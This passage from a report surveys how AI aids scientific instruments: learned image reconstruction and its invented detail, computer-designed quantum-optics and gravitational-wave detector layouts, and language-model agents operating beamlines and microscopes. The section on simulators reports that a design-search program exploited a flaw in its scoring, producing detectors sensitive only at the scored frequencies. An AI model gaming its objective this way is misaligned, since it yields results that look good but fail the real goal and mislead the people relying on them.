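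The network did worst on complicated crystals tilted away from the beam, where it recovered only the coarse structure. It also needs microscope settings close to those it was trained on. X-ray networks have had similar trouble, and *Towards generalizable deep ptychography neural networks* (2025) calls successes on real X-ray data scarce. *Contrast-invariant deep ptychography neural networks* (2026) tries to improve this by rescaling the network's output for each new sample to match the measurements.

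In one sample, Loehr and colleagues' network separated atoms 0.4 Å apart more clearly than the slower program did. The sample was two twisted layers of a well-known material, so the researchers could tell that the atoms belonged there. In an unfamiliar material, the extra sharpness might come from the data or from the 16,000 crystals the network was trained on.

### Invented detail

Learned reconstruction can add realistic detail that is not in the sample. Suppose a detector records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and the sum is 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. A network trained on pictures with sharp edges may output 9 and 1. The result looks sharp and agrees with the measurement, but the edge may not exist.

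*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem comes from the measurement as well as the network. If a method always produces a realistic image that fits the measurement, its invented details can be no larger than the greatest difference between any two such images. The paper also cites a study of software that speeds up MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 percent of the fast scans, but 84.8 percent contained new artifacts. In two patients, false marks in the brain resembled disease, but other scans showed nothing there.

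Ptychography can produce misleading images even when no training data is involved. Ribet, Danaie, Varnavides and colleagues (2026), in *Real-space overlap is not enough*, scanned gold particles with beams that converged at different angles. At the narrowest angle, the scattered beams did not overlap on the detector, so they did not interfere and the detector could not record their relative phases, even though the spots on the sample overlapped generously. When the group processed the same data twice from different random starting points, some atoms changed position between the images and some changed from bright to dark. The rows of atoms had the right spacing and direction every time, so each image looked convincing by itself.

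There are several ways to look for invented detail:

- Run the reconstruction again from different starting points. Detail that changes is not secure. Detail that stays the same may still be wrong, because every run of a network shares the same training.
- Hold back some of the measurements and check whether the image predicts them.
- Test the method on known samples that contain something absent from its training, such as a missing atom.
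- Remove the suspicious detail from the image and calculate what the detector would have recorded without it. If the difference is smaller than the noise, the measurement is no evidence for the detail.
- Measure the sample in another way, as the radiologists did.

Some programs can also show which parts of an image are most at risk, the aim of *CHEM* (2025).

### When software is not enough

Researchers can also run the test of removing a detail before they build or buy anything. They can simulate two samples that differ only in the feature of interest and calculate what the existing detector would record from each. If noise would hide the difference, no program can recover it from the detector's data alone. The researchers then need different hardware, a longer exposure or reliable knowledge from elsewhere, such as the regular sites in Duan and colleagues' crystal.

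When software does work, something else usually becomes the limit. *Near-infrared lensless holographic microscopy on a standard sensor for label-free mesoscale imaging* (Wdowiak, Arcab and colleagues, 2026) describes a microscope with no lens, in which a computer forms the image from the interference pattern on an ordinary camera chip. Its limit is depth, because thick tissue scatters the light repeatedly and scrambles the pattern. Switching from visible to near-infrared light made test shapes distinguishable through 1.4 millimetres of artificial tissue instead of 0.35, even though the chip detected only 0.19 percent of the light at that wavelength. In real mouse tissue, the microscope reached 0.25 millimetres in brain and 0.06 in liver.

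### How long these instruments took

| Instrument | Idea or first trial | Last major part | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron ptychography finer than the lens allows, at atomic scale | 1960s | Cornell's detector, 2016 | 2018 |
| Localisation microscopy | 1995 | A protein that light switches on, 2002 | 2006 |
| Event Horizon Telescope | 1990 | The combined dishes in Chile, 2017 | 2019 |

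Electron ptychography took about 50 years from the initial idea and the Event Horizon Telescope took 29, both longer than the 25 years for nanopore sequencing. Localisation microscopy took only 11 years, but that is still much longer than the scanning tunneling microscope took. The three computational instruments each took two to four years once the last major part was available. Software can therefore save a lot of time when it removes the need for a new part like the direct detectors for cryo-electron microscopy, which took about a decade to develop.

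Changing only the software can be even quicker. Lai and colleagues needed no new observations, and each of Loehr and colleagues' networks trained in about 64 hours, though writing the programs and simulating the examples took longer. Fourier ptychography probably had the most avoidable delay. Weak lenses, digital cameras and LEDs had been on sale for years, and Helen Faulkner and John Rodenburg had published a reliable method for overlapping measurements in 2004. About another decade passed before someone put an LED grid under a microscope and used it this way.

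## Designing instruments with AI

The parts of the Fourier ptychography microscope were all on sale for years before anyone arranged them in the right way. Computers can now search for such arrangements. Physicists have built at least two table-top experiments from layouts that computers found, but nothing as large as a gravitational-wave detector.

### How many layouts there are

Engineers have used computers for decades to tune the settings of an instrument's parts, such as how much light a mirror reflects. *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (2026), a *Nature* review by Klimesch, Arlt and colleagues, describes how researchers have begun using AI methods to propose entirely new layouts, meaning which parts an instrument has and how they connect.

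There are too many layouts to try them all. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, counted those possible with one laser and a few optical elements. Each element is either a mirror or a beam splitter, which lets some of the light straight through and sends the rest to the side. Suppose there are *n* beam splitters and *m* mirrors. Each beam splitter can face either of two ways. The first has one possible place, and since every beam splitter creates new paths for the light, the second has three and the third has five. That leaves 3*n* + 1 places for the mirrors, and a place can hold more than one. The number of layouts is

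2ⁿ × [1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1)] × C(3n + m, m)

where C(3*n* + *m*, *m*) counts the ways to share out the mirrors. Two beam splitters and one mirror give 4 × 3 × 7 = 84 layouts. Adding up every mix of three elements gives 225, five elements give 59,759, and eight give more than a billion. The figure Krenn and colleagues quote for ten elements, more than 100 million, is therefore very cautious. Even so, a computer that spent one minute tuning each of 100 million layouts would need 190 years.

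### MELVIN and PyTheus

Mario Krenn began with quantum optics, where experiments use a short list of standard parts. His program MELVIN combined photon sources, beam splitters, mirrors, prisms and holograms, simulated each arrangement, and kept those that produced the quantum state he wanted. It also reused combinations that had worked on simpler problems. One result in early 2016 made so little sense that Krenn first suspected a bug, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*.

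Later programs describe an experiment as a graph, a set of dots joined by lines. Each dot is a photon's path, and each line is a source that can put a pair of photons into the two paths it joins. PyTheus, which Krenn's team began using in 2021, starts with a graph that covers all experiments of a given size. It adjusts the strength of every line until the calculated output matches the target, and removes any line that ends up with no strength. According to *Anubuddhi* (2025), PyTheus has found over 100 layouts. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) explains that a program called Klaus can find layouts with the fewest possible parts by treating the task partly as a logic puzzle.

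One PyTheus layout entangles two photons that have never interacted. Entangled particles are linked so that they can't be fully described separately. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to do this with four photons, starting with A entangled with B, and C with D. Measuring B and C together destroys them but leaves A and D entangled. When Krenn's student Sören Arlt asked PyTheus for the best way to do this, its answer looked nothing like Zeilinger's design. It was simpler and borrowed from a different branch of optics. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The team confirmed the design mathematically, and in December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

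In the other well-documented case, from 2018, Krenn, Zeilinger and two colleagues entangled three photons in a more complex way than anyone had before, with the help of a layout from MELVIN. *ESQUERANTO* (Armezzani, Jaouni and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicists have built several computer-designed quantum experiments, and cites these two.

### Turning the layout into a setting

Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), who had led efforts to optimise LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, wanted to apply Krenn's approach to gravitational waves. LIGO is an interferometer, in which a beam splitter sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms and the returning beams interfere. A passing gravitational wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other, which changes the light at the output. Extra mirrors send light back in so that more circulates.

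A computer can adjust a mirror's reflectivity in small steps and check whether each step helps, but it can't add a mirror in small steps. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Adhikari solved this by starting with far more parts than a design needs. Their general interferometer is a square grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets through almost all the light has almost no effect, so turning a setting up or down can remove a part or put it back. The right settings turn the grid into LIGO, and others produce designs nobody has drawn. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings, and a five-by-five grid has 463.

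Their program, Urania, then searches as follows:

1. It fills a pool with thousands of grids, most with random settings.
2. It picks 1,000 of them, favouring the better ones, and changes each slightly so that the search doesn't get stuck.
3. It improves all 1,000 at the same time, by repeatedly working out which small changes to the settings would help most.
4. It puts any improved grid back in the pool in place of the old one.
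5. Meanwhile, it takes other grids and removes parts that make no difference, then adds the simpler versions to the pool.

To score a grid, the program calculates the noise at the output, divides it by the response to a gravitational wave, and repeats this at 100 frequencies. It subtracts points if too much light passes through a mirror or reaches the detector. The search took about 1.5 million CPU-hours, or 170 years on a single processor. Scores stayed almost level for long periods and then jumped when the program found a new technique.

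### Fifty designs and what they improve on

The published collection contains 50 designs. Krenn and colleagues compared them with Voyager, a proposed upgrade to LIGO, after tuning more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency range. The tuning makes the comparison fair, because a design can then beat Voyager only by having a better layout.

A detector that is *s* times as sensitive can detect the same event *s* times as far away, so it covers a volume of space

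V ∝ s³

times as large. Kuthunur (2025), in *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, reports from the published paper that one design is 1.6 times as sensitive to supernovae as Voyager. Since 1.6³ is 4.1, it could detect about four times as many. The largest gain is a 50-fold increase in volume, or about 3.7 times the sensitivity. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* explains that this applies to the vibrations left after two neutron stars collide, and puts the gain for a general-purpose detector of black holes at only two to five times the volume. Nobody has yet detected a gravitational wave from a supernova or from the aftermath of a neutron-star collision. If Voyager would see one such event in a thousand years, 50 times as many would still be only one every 20 years.

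Adhikari has also given a much smaller figure, telling Quanta Magazine that LIGO's detectors would have had "something like 10 or 15%" better sensitivity all along if the program's ideas had been available when they were being built. He was estimating what one idea could have added to the existing LIGO. The 50-fold figure is for volume, not sensitivity, and compares a completely different layout with a future detector in one range of frequencies. A 10 to 15 percent improvement in sensitivity increases the volume by 33 to 52 percent, so LIGO would have detected perhaps a third to a half more events.

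Nobody has built any of the 50 designs at any size, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity. The group suggests testing the main idea of one of them with a small prototype in its laboratory.

### Designs are only as good as the simulator

A search program will exploit any mistake in the way it scores designs. When Krenn and colleagues scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced detectors that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies and useless between them. They noticed because the results were absurd, but a less obvious error in the physics could go unnoticed until someone had built the instrument.

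A more realistic problem was heat in the mirrors' coatings, which makes their surfaces tremble. The main search did not account for this. Several of the best designs used very short cavities (pairs of facing mirrors that trap light) with 10-gram mirrors, and the team calculated that these would tremble unacceptably. Longer cavities allow a wider beam, which averages out more of the trembling, so the team raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again. Some designs still need better coatings to reach their full sensitivity.

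Caltech Experimental Gravity lists other effects the searches left out, including heat in the fibres that hold the mirrors, changes in the gravitational pull of the nearby ground, and noise from keeping the mirrors aligned. Some beam splitters would also have to match their design to within about 0.1 percent. Many of the designs use two lasers, while LIGO uses one. Keeping two lasers in step precisely enough may be beyond current technology, though splitting a single laser might avoid the problem.

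The telescope shows how much such omissions can matter. A program that simulated perfect lenses would never have proposed a mask over most of the front lens, because a mask improves only a badly shaped lens. To find the mask, the program would have needed measurements like Willach's of real spectacle lenses.

### Only the parts on the list

Urania and PyTheus rearrange parts that their programmers have listed, which can be very useful. Kepler improved the telescope by changing its layout, and a program that simulated how lenses bend light could have found his design in seconds. But cryo-electron microscopy needed a better detector, and nanopore sequencing needed a suitable pore and enzyme. Rearranging the existing parts would not have supplied them.

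Krenn and colleagues say their approach needs a very large number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear way to score the results. Interferometer design meets all three conditions, but the search for nanopore enzymes had no such simulator.

One way to widen the search is to simulate more kinds of physics together. Krenn's group has written XLuminA, which designs light microscopes and has rediscovered several well-known techniques and found a new one. Another of the group's programs, ESQUERANTO, combines the quantum behaviour of single photons with the way beams spread and focus. Armezzani and colleagues describe a way it found to prepare eight photons in a state useful for precise measurement. Ten photons enter five beam splitters, and when two detectors each register one photon, the other eight are in that state. This happens about six times as often as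 in the best human design. The calculation assumes that three of the beams start with exactly three photons each, which is hard to arrange, so the gain in a real laboratory could be much smaller.

### Months to understand a design

Adhikari recalled that the first designs looked like "alien things" and that he would have rejected them if they had come from a student. Even after simplifying one, the team took months to work out how it worked. The program had added a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the output. The team realised that the ring probably used a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had described decades earlier and nobody had tried. As with Taq polymerase, a useful idea was already in print, but the program reached it by trial and calculation, without drawing on the literature.

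Krenn's group also reports that developing and running the search took about two years, and that many of the tricks it found are still alien to them (*AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light).

Understanding why a design works matters more when the design is expensive to build. The Nanjing group could test a strange layout on an optical table. But a government asked to pay for kilometres of vacuum tube will want to know why the detector should work, and engineers who don't understand it will struggle to diagnose faults. Klimesch and Krenn, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, argue that new tools for interpreting such designs will be essential.

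A language model can help by writing a program instead of a single layout. An ordinary search might find one layout for four photons and an unrelated one for six, and experiments with more photons soon become too slow to simulate. Arlt, Krenn and colleagues trained a model to write short programs that take the number of photons and print a suitable layout, a method they call meta-design. People can read the program to see the pattern, as the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* points out. They can also check it on small cases before using it on large ones, though a pattern that works up to eight photons could still fail at ten. Gragera Garcés's *Meta-design* (2026) reports that some of the layouts were previously unknown, but that the model worked only within the limits of its training.

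### Faster simulators

Urania used most of its 1.5 million CPU-hours to run the simulator. With an ordinary simulator, a program needs 188 runs to find out which way to change 187 settings for a single step, one as a starting point and one more for each setting. Klimesch and colleagues' Differometor works backwards through the calculation and gets all 187 answers with about as much computation as a few runs.

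Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate the simulator. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, trained one on a million random designs, fewer than 5 percent of which kept the light at safe levels. They used the network to find better designs, checked those with the simulator, and added the results to the training data. They did this five times. The table shows how long each method took to reach the same sensitivity.

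| Size of grid | Settings | Real simulator only | With the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 29 | 1 hour 10 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 2 × 2 | 85 | 6 hours 5 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 3 × 3 | 169 | 32 hours 15 minutes | 3 hours 24 minutes |

The network hardly helped with the smallest grid but made the search more than nine times as fast with the largest. The real simulator still does the final evaluation, so a faster search doesn't make the designs more realistic. It does free computing time for simulating effects that earlier searches left out.

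### Language models as detector designers

In *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design*, Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models can design particle detectors without special training. They gave four models two simplified tasks, each with a fixed budget for sensors. In one, the models had to place layers of sensors in a calorimeter, a block of material that measures a particle's energy by absorbing it. In the other, they had to place tracking stations before and after a magnet, so that a particle's momentum could be calculated from the bend in its path.

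The models proposed a design, received the scores of the best designs so far, and tried again, up to 350 times. A separate program corrected designs that broke the rules. In some runs, an ordinary optimiser then adjusted the positions of the layers or stations. Zoccheddu and colleagues compared the results with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the task from scratch by building many detectors and receiving a score for each.

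| Designer | Calorimeter error (%) | Momentum error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced parts | 25.2 | 13.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 18.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.1 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.1 | 9.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with optimiser | 18.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with optimiser | 19.2 | 8.0 |

These figures are for particles at 100 gigaelectronvolts, and the calorimeter figures are for hadrons, the family that includes protons. Working alone, the models achieved roughly half to three-quarters of reinforcement learning's improvement over even spacing. With the optimiser, three of the four matched reinforcement learning on one of the two measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro on calorimeter error and GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on momentum error. The models did less well on electrons and photons in the calorimeter, where three of the four working alone did slightly worse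 than even spacing. In the same task, GPT-OSS-120B with the optimiser produced a hadron error of 51.6 percent, which is odd because the scoring rule should have penalised such a design heavily.

Reinforcement learning performed best, but people had to set up the problem for it, including the moves it could make and how to score them. Zoccheddu and colleagues suggest that language models could do this setup and leave the fine optimisation to other programs. They tested models from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the table probably understates what a language model can now do alone.

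### Designing the hardware and software together

Physicists usually settle the hardware of a large experiment before writing the analysis software. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (2026) argues for treating both as one problem. For example, a designer who judged the direct detectors in cryo-electron microscopy without the software that corrects for movement would have underrated them.

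*Agentic AI Detector Co-design and Optimization in Vertically Integrated Differentiable Full Simulations* (2026) describes an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) optimizing the design of a crystal calorimeter. For each shape the agent considers, an inner calculation finds the best software settings, and an outer calculation then compares the shapes. Physicists still had to guide the agent to keep its proposals relevant to the experiment.

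This works best when every design choice is a number that can change gradually. Many choices, such as which material to use, can't be varied that way. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning for these choices, because the method needs only a score for each design.

### Whether general-purpose models remove the limits

The limits described above mostly come from how narrow the programs are. Urania could not add a missing source of noise to its simulator, suggest a part not on its list, or explain what it had found. A general-purpose model can at least attempt all three.

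Models can already write simulators. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an agent that reads a request or a published paper, builds a simple simulation of the experiment, and tries changes to the detector's shape and materials. This removes much of the work of starting a search, but a simulation built from a paper will lack any details the paper omits.

Models can also look for parts in the literature. A model would have had a good chance of finding the enzymes that PCR and nanopore sequencing needed, since papers had already described both. AI programs can even propose proteins that don't exist in nature. A part like the direct detector is harder, because somebody has to make and test the chips.

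The strongest evidence so far comes from physicists at the University of Maryland, who used AI agents on six problems from their own research. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), they report useful results on all six. The agents turned a published idea for a waveguide, a structure that channels microwaves, into a design that met the laboratory's requirements and was ready to make. They also found a sequence of control pulses that performed more than ten times better in simulation. The agents' neural network and their model of how a crystal defect responds to light substantially outperformed the group's own published versions.

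These cases are stronger evidence than the detector benchmarks, because the problems were real and the physicists knew what a good answer looked like. But the group chose the problems, the pulse sequence has so far been better only in simulation, and the waveguide started from somebody else's concept. So general-purpose models have greatly shortened the step from an idea to a buildable design, at least for small devices. There is less evidence that they can supply the idea for a new kind of instrument. The two computer-designed layouts that physicists have built and tested came from the narrow programs.

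## Building and running instruments with AI

Once an instrument has been designed, people or robots still have to make and align its parts, get trustworthy readings from it and keep it running. AI systems can now do much of the operation and some of the alignment, but they have done little to speed up making the parts.

### Making and assembling parts

Robots already help to build particle detectors, which need large numbers of identical pieces. ATLAS, one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, is getting a new inner tracker made of silicon modules, and each module has to sit within 50 µm of its planned position. *First stave results towards mitigating sensor fracturing with interposers* (2025) describes a robotic gantry, a motor-driven arm on a frame, that applies the glue, measures positions and takes pictures. The gantry in *AMS-L0 silicon ladder assembly with high precision by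 gantry* (2025) also picks up the sensors, places them and inspects the result. In *Activities of the Korea ALICE group for the development and production* (2025), a Korean group working on ALICE, another detector at the collider, tried an industrial chip-placing machine on dummy modules, and the gaps between sensors stayed within 150 µm. Robots can also do some of the testing. In *Quality control and quality assurance evaluation of ALFE2, a large-dynamic-range front-end ASIC* (2026), a robotic arm loads readout chips into a test socket and can sort them by result.

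These machines use cameras to find the parts, but they mostly follow programs that engineers wrote for one product. They save the most work when a project needs hundreds of copies, and the first prototype of a new instrument rarely does.

Fermilab, an accelerator laboratory near Chicago, has used a robot arm for a less repetitive job. Its new accelerator needs strings of hollow metal cavities, and a speck of dust inside a cavity can spoil its performance. The people in the clean room are the main source of dust. Parise, Aiazzi and Narug (2026) report in *First Cobotic-Assisted String Assembly of PIP-II SSR2 Cavities at Fermilab* that the arm positioned nine flexible connectors and three couplers, which feed in radio power, for a string of five cavities. An operator still had to stand close to the open cavities and judge the alignment by eye. The assembly took about four weeks in September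 and October 2025.

The Fermilab team has since automated aligning and seating a coupler. Two AI vision models find the bolt holes on the cavity's rim, and the arm uses several views to calculate the rim's position, then presses the coupler into place. This takes about a minute, but people still put in the bolts, and development took three years. The main benefit is that nobody has to stand next to an open cavity. Parise and colleagues don't claim the string took less time than it would have by hand.

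A laboratory can 3D-print a simple part such as a bracket overnight instead of waiting weeks for a workshop, but it can't print a telescope mirror or a silicon sensor. There seems to be little published evidence that AI has sped up the machining or polishing of instrument parts.

### Waits that remain

Several steps still take weeks or years. The times below are approximate.

| Step | Example | Time |
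|---|---|---|
| Waiting for suppliers | Average delivery time for chips in the 2022 shortage | 6 months |
| Making a custom chip | One run through a chip factory | 3 months, or more for advanced chips |
| Casting and polishing a large mirror | One 8.4-metre segment of the Giant Magellan Telescope | 4 years |
| Pumping out air | One of LIGO's four-kilometre tubes | 40 days |
| Growing a large crystal | Crystals for the lasers of the US National Ignition Facility | 2 years by the old method, 2 months by a newer one |
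| Clean-room assembly | Fermilab's string of five cavities | 4 weeks |

Pumping down a vacuum chamber is slow because water clings to the walls and comes off gradually. In an unheated metal chamber, the water comes off at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the time since pumping began. If the pressure is low enough for a rough test after 10 hours, reaching a tenth of that pressure takes about 100 hours, and a hundredth takes about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Engineers often bake the chamber to drive the water off faster, but heating and cooling it also takes time.

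Better methods can shorten some of these waits. Researchers now grow the laser crystals about ten times as fast as before, and AI might help find more such improvements. But someone has to test each proposed improvement on the slow process itself. Four successive versions of a detector chip, for example, would spend about a year in the factory even if a computer designed each one overnight.

### Aligning a laser

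Optical instruments are hard to align because moving one part by a tenth of a millimetre can make the signal disappear, leaving nothing to guide further adjustment. *A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery* (Choi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that builds a working laser from ten parts scattered on a table.

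The arm first uses cameras to put each part roughly in place. For the sensitive parts, it then makes a small trial move and measures how far the laser beam shifts. If the beam starts at a distance *y* from its target, and a trial move of Δ*x* shifts it by Δ*y*, the next move is

−Δx (y + Δy) / Δy

Suppose the beam is 2 millimetres off target, and moving a lens by 0.5 millimetres reduces the error to 1.6 millimetres. Then Δ*y* is −0.4, and the formula gives a further move of 2 millimetres in the same direction.

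A motorised tool tilts the mirrors by turning their adjustment knobs, and a program chooses each new setting based on the results of earlier ones. In a test with ten different starting positions, the system made the beams overlap every time, in about five or six tries.

The robot could also repair the finished laser. When the researchers moved the lens by about a centimetre, it restored the beam in all 10 trials, taking just under three minutes on average. When they turned all four mirror knobs at random, it succeeded in 9 out of 10 trials, taking about three minutes.

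People had mounted every part in advance in a 3D-printed housing with magnets and a printed marker, and they supplied the layout. In the group's earlier paper, *AI-Driven Robotics for Free-Space Optics* (Uddin, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), a language model produced the layout too, and the robot used it to build a Michelson interferometer, a simple relative of LIGO. The group had trained the model on four standard kinds of optical setup. Physicists have been building all four for decades, so they already knew that the layouts worked.

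### Quieter mirrors at LIGO

A control system has to keep correcting the angles of LIGO's mirrors because the ground moves slowly under them, partly from ocean waves, and the powerful laser light pushes on them. Sensors measure each tilt, and the controller applies a small force to undo it. But the sensors are noisy, and the controller turns some of that noise into real shaking of the mirrors. LIGO (2025) compares this to the faint hiss of noise-cancelling headphones in a quiet room.

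The shaking is most harmful between 10 and 30 hertz (cycles per second), where LIGO would detect the mergers of very heavy black holes. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO* calls control noise the dominant limit on sensitivity below 30 hertz. A gentler controller would add less noise, but it might lose control of the mirrors.

Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, used reinforcement learning to look for a better compromise. They measured how the mirrors respond, built a simulation from the measurements, and trained a neural network in it. Filters split the simulated signals by frequency, and the network received separate scores between 0 and 1 for keeping the mirrors aligned, for adding little noise between 8 and 30 hertz, and for avoiding new noise above 40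 hertz. The reward was the product of the three scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, but their product is only 0.08, so the network could not make up for a low score on one task with high scores on the others. The researchers also varied the simulated ground motion and the instability of the mirrors so that the network would not depend on one set of conditions.

They then ran the network on the real detector in Livingston, Louisiana, without further training. On 5 December 2024 it controlled one kind of mirror tilt, the hardest to stabilise, for more than ten minutes. It reduced the control noise from that tilt more than 30-fold between 10 and 30 hertz, and up to 100-fold in parts of that range. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the network worked as well on the hardware as in simulation.

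The reduction applies to one control loop, and LIGO has hundreds of motions to stabilise, so the detector did not become 30 times as sensitive. The 2024 tests lasted well over an hour in total, and LIGO still described the method as a proof of concept in September 2025. The result came about four years after a physicist first approached Google DeepMind for help. It is still the strongest evidence that AI can improve the control of a large instrument, because the team tested the method on the real detector and compared it with a controller that experts had already refined.

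### Agents that run instruments

Language models can now operate instruments that weren't designed for them, by writing the commands a person would otherwise type. Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, tested this at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. On an X-ray microscope, agents had to set up a scan, find a particle in an image and move the beam there. The hardest task was to compare two kinds of image and choose a bright particle that stood apart from the others, and only OpenAI's o3 model did this consistently over four trials. The system stored people's corrections for later use, which helped the agents write better commands but hardly improved their reading of images.

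The Argonne agents also ran a robot that makes thin plastic films. They took the coating temperature and speed from a published paper and worked out the sequence of movements, with some correction from people. People also had to approve the code before the robot ran it. Without corrections, every model did much worse on the longer tasks than on the simplest one.

Agents have since run real experiments for much longer. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) describes the first deployment of a team of language-model agents at a synchrotron in regular use. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues had agents map films of tiny crystals at another synchrotron, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, for more than 50 hours over three sessions. One agent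 ran the beamline, another analysed the data, and a third used a statistical program to choose where to measure next. One scientist set the goals and changed them along the way. Between 59 and 68 percent of error corrections involved more than one participant, human or AI, so the agents often needed help to find or fix a mistake.

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Q-DEVBENCH, a benchmark for comparing agents on 37 tasks based on real measurements in condensed-matter physics. One task is to image a crystal surface, count its atomic steps and measure their height. The instruments are virtual, and their readings mostly come from data that physicists recorded earlier.

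Ten combinations of model and software tried every task five times, 1,850 runs in total. A language model graded the results from 0 to 4, and the average was 1.89. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 2.22. The agents met 70 to 83 percent of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28 to 46 percent of those for analysing them. They usually collected the data, then used the wrong formula or extracted the wrong number.

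Poor reasoning about physics explains only part of this gap. When Cai and colleagues gave the agents clean data and asked only for the analysis, Opus 4.6 met 79 percent of the analysis criteria instead of 46. Running the instruments had apparently taken up the agents' working memory or left them with worse data. The newest models are stronger than any in the test, so the scores probably understate what agents can do today. But virtual instruments don't drift or break, and agents face no penalty for wasting a day on a slow scan, so the same agents might do worse in a real laboratory.

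### An electron microscope for the night shift

In September 2026 a Chinese company launched the AiSEM F1, a scanning electron microscope with a built-in AI agent. The company's founder, Pan Yu, says in the newspaper profile *让电镜自己“上班”* ("Letting the electron microscope go to work by itself", Zhang 2026) that it can take 304 images of 38 samples in about five and a half hours after a single setup. During one demonstration, a child touched the machine and stripes appeared in the image. The agent pointed them out and suggested retaking the image, although nobody had told it that stripes were bad.

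The company's figures work out to just under nine minutes per sample. Pan says a human operator takes between 5 and 30 minutes or more, so the machine is not dramatically faster, but it can run overnight unattended. Pan also admits that the agent does not always choose the right place to image. It found carbon nanotubes in a battery electrode only after people had corrected it several times.

### Starting an instrument that has never worked

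Running an established instrument is much easier than getting a new one to work for the first time. If an established microscope gives a bad image, the operator can compare it with yesterday's good one. The MIT robot repaired its laser in a similar way, by comparing the positions of the parts with those it had stored while the laser was working. A new kind of instrument has no earlier good image to compare with, and a bad one could be caused by the alignment, a faulty part, the software, the design itself or a supplier's wrong figure, as with the ceramic in the scanning tunneling microscope.

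Language models can help with the software for a new setup. Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (*Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, 2025) built a camera with one light sensor, which forms an image by scanning the sample point by point. ChatGPT wrote the control code in small steps, and the researchers tested each step before starting the next. But they assembled the hardware themselves, from commercial parts and to a known design.

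*Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms* (Hellert, 2026) comes closer to commissioning, but only in simulation. An AI agent wrote procedures for starting up a particle accelerator ring at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Each procedure had to get a beam circulating in 50 simulated copies of the ring, all with different random errors. The experts' procedure needed about 208 particle injections on average, and the agent's best one needed 20.

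Most of that improvement came from removing cautious or redundant steps, and the experts had not designed their procedure to save injections. In a harder test, where some simulated magnets were wired backwards and some beam sensors were dead, the agent found a procedure that corrected about as many errors as the experts' with 679 injections instead of 713, a saving of only 5 percent. The simulation also contained only the kinds of fault that someone had thought to include.

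There seems to be no published case of an AI system commissioning a new kind of real instrument. Particle physicists still treat the more modest aim of operating and calibrating experiments automatically as a future goal. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2026) lists it among its "grand challenges".

Researchers could use a robot like MIT's to test, on a small scale, whether an AI system can commission an instrument. They could give it one of the simpler computer-generated optical layouts that nobody has built, include one part that doesn't meet its specification, and see whether the system can get the experiment working and identify the bad part.

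## Estimating how long the next instrument will take

AI has made some stages of developing an instrument much faster and has hardly changed others. To work out the effect on the total time, we need to know what share of that time each stage used to take and how many times faster it has become.

### The calculation

Suppose a stage used to take a fraction *f* of the whole time and is now *s* times faster. It then takes *f*/*s* of the old total. Adding up all the stages gives the new total as a fraction of the old one, and the overall speed-up is

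1 / Σ(f / s)

Here is the calculation for an imaginary instrument, with invented shares:

| Stage | Share of the old time | Design 20 times faster | Other stages also 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Fabrication | 40% | 40% | 13.3% |
| Calibration | 25% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Adoption | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| New total | 100% | 81% | 27.7% |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

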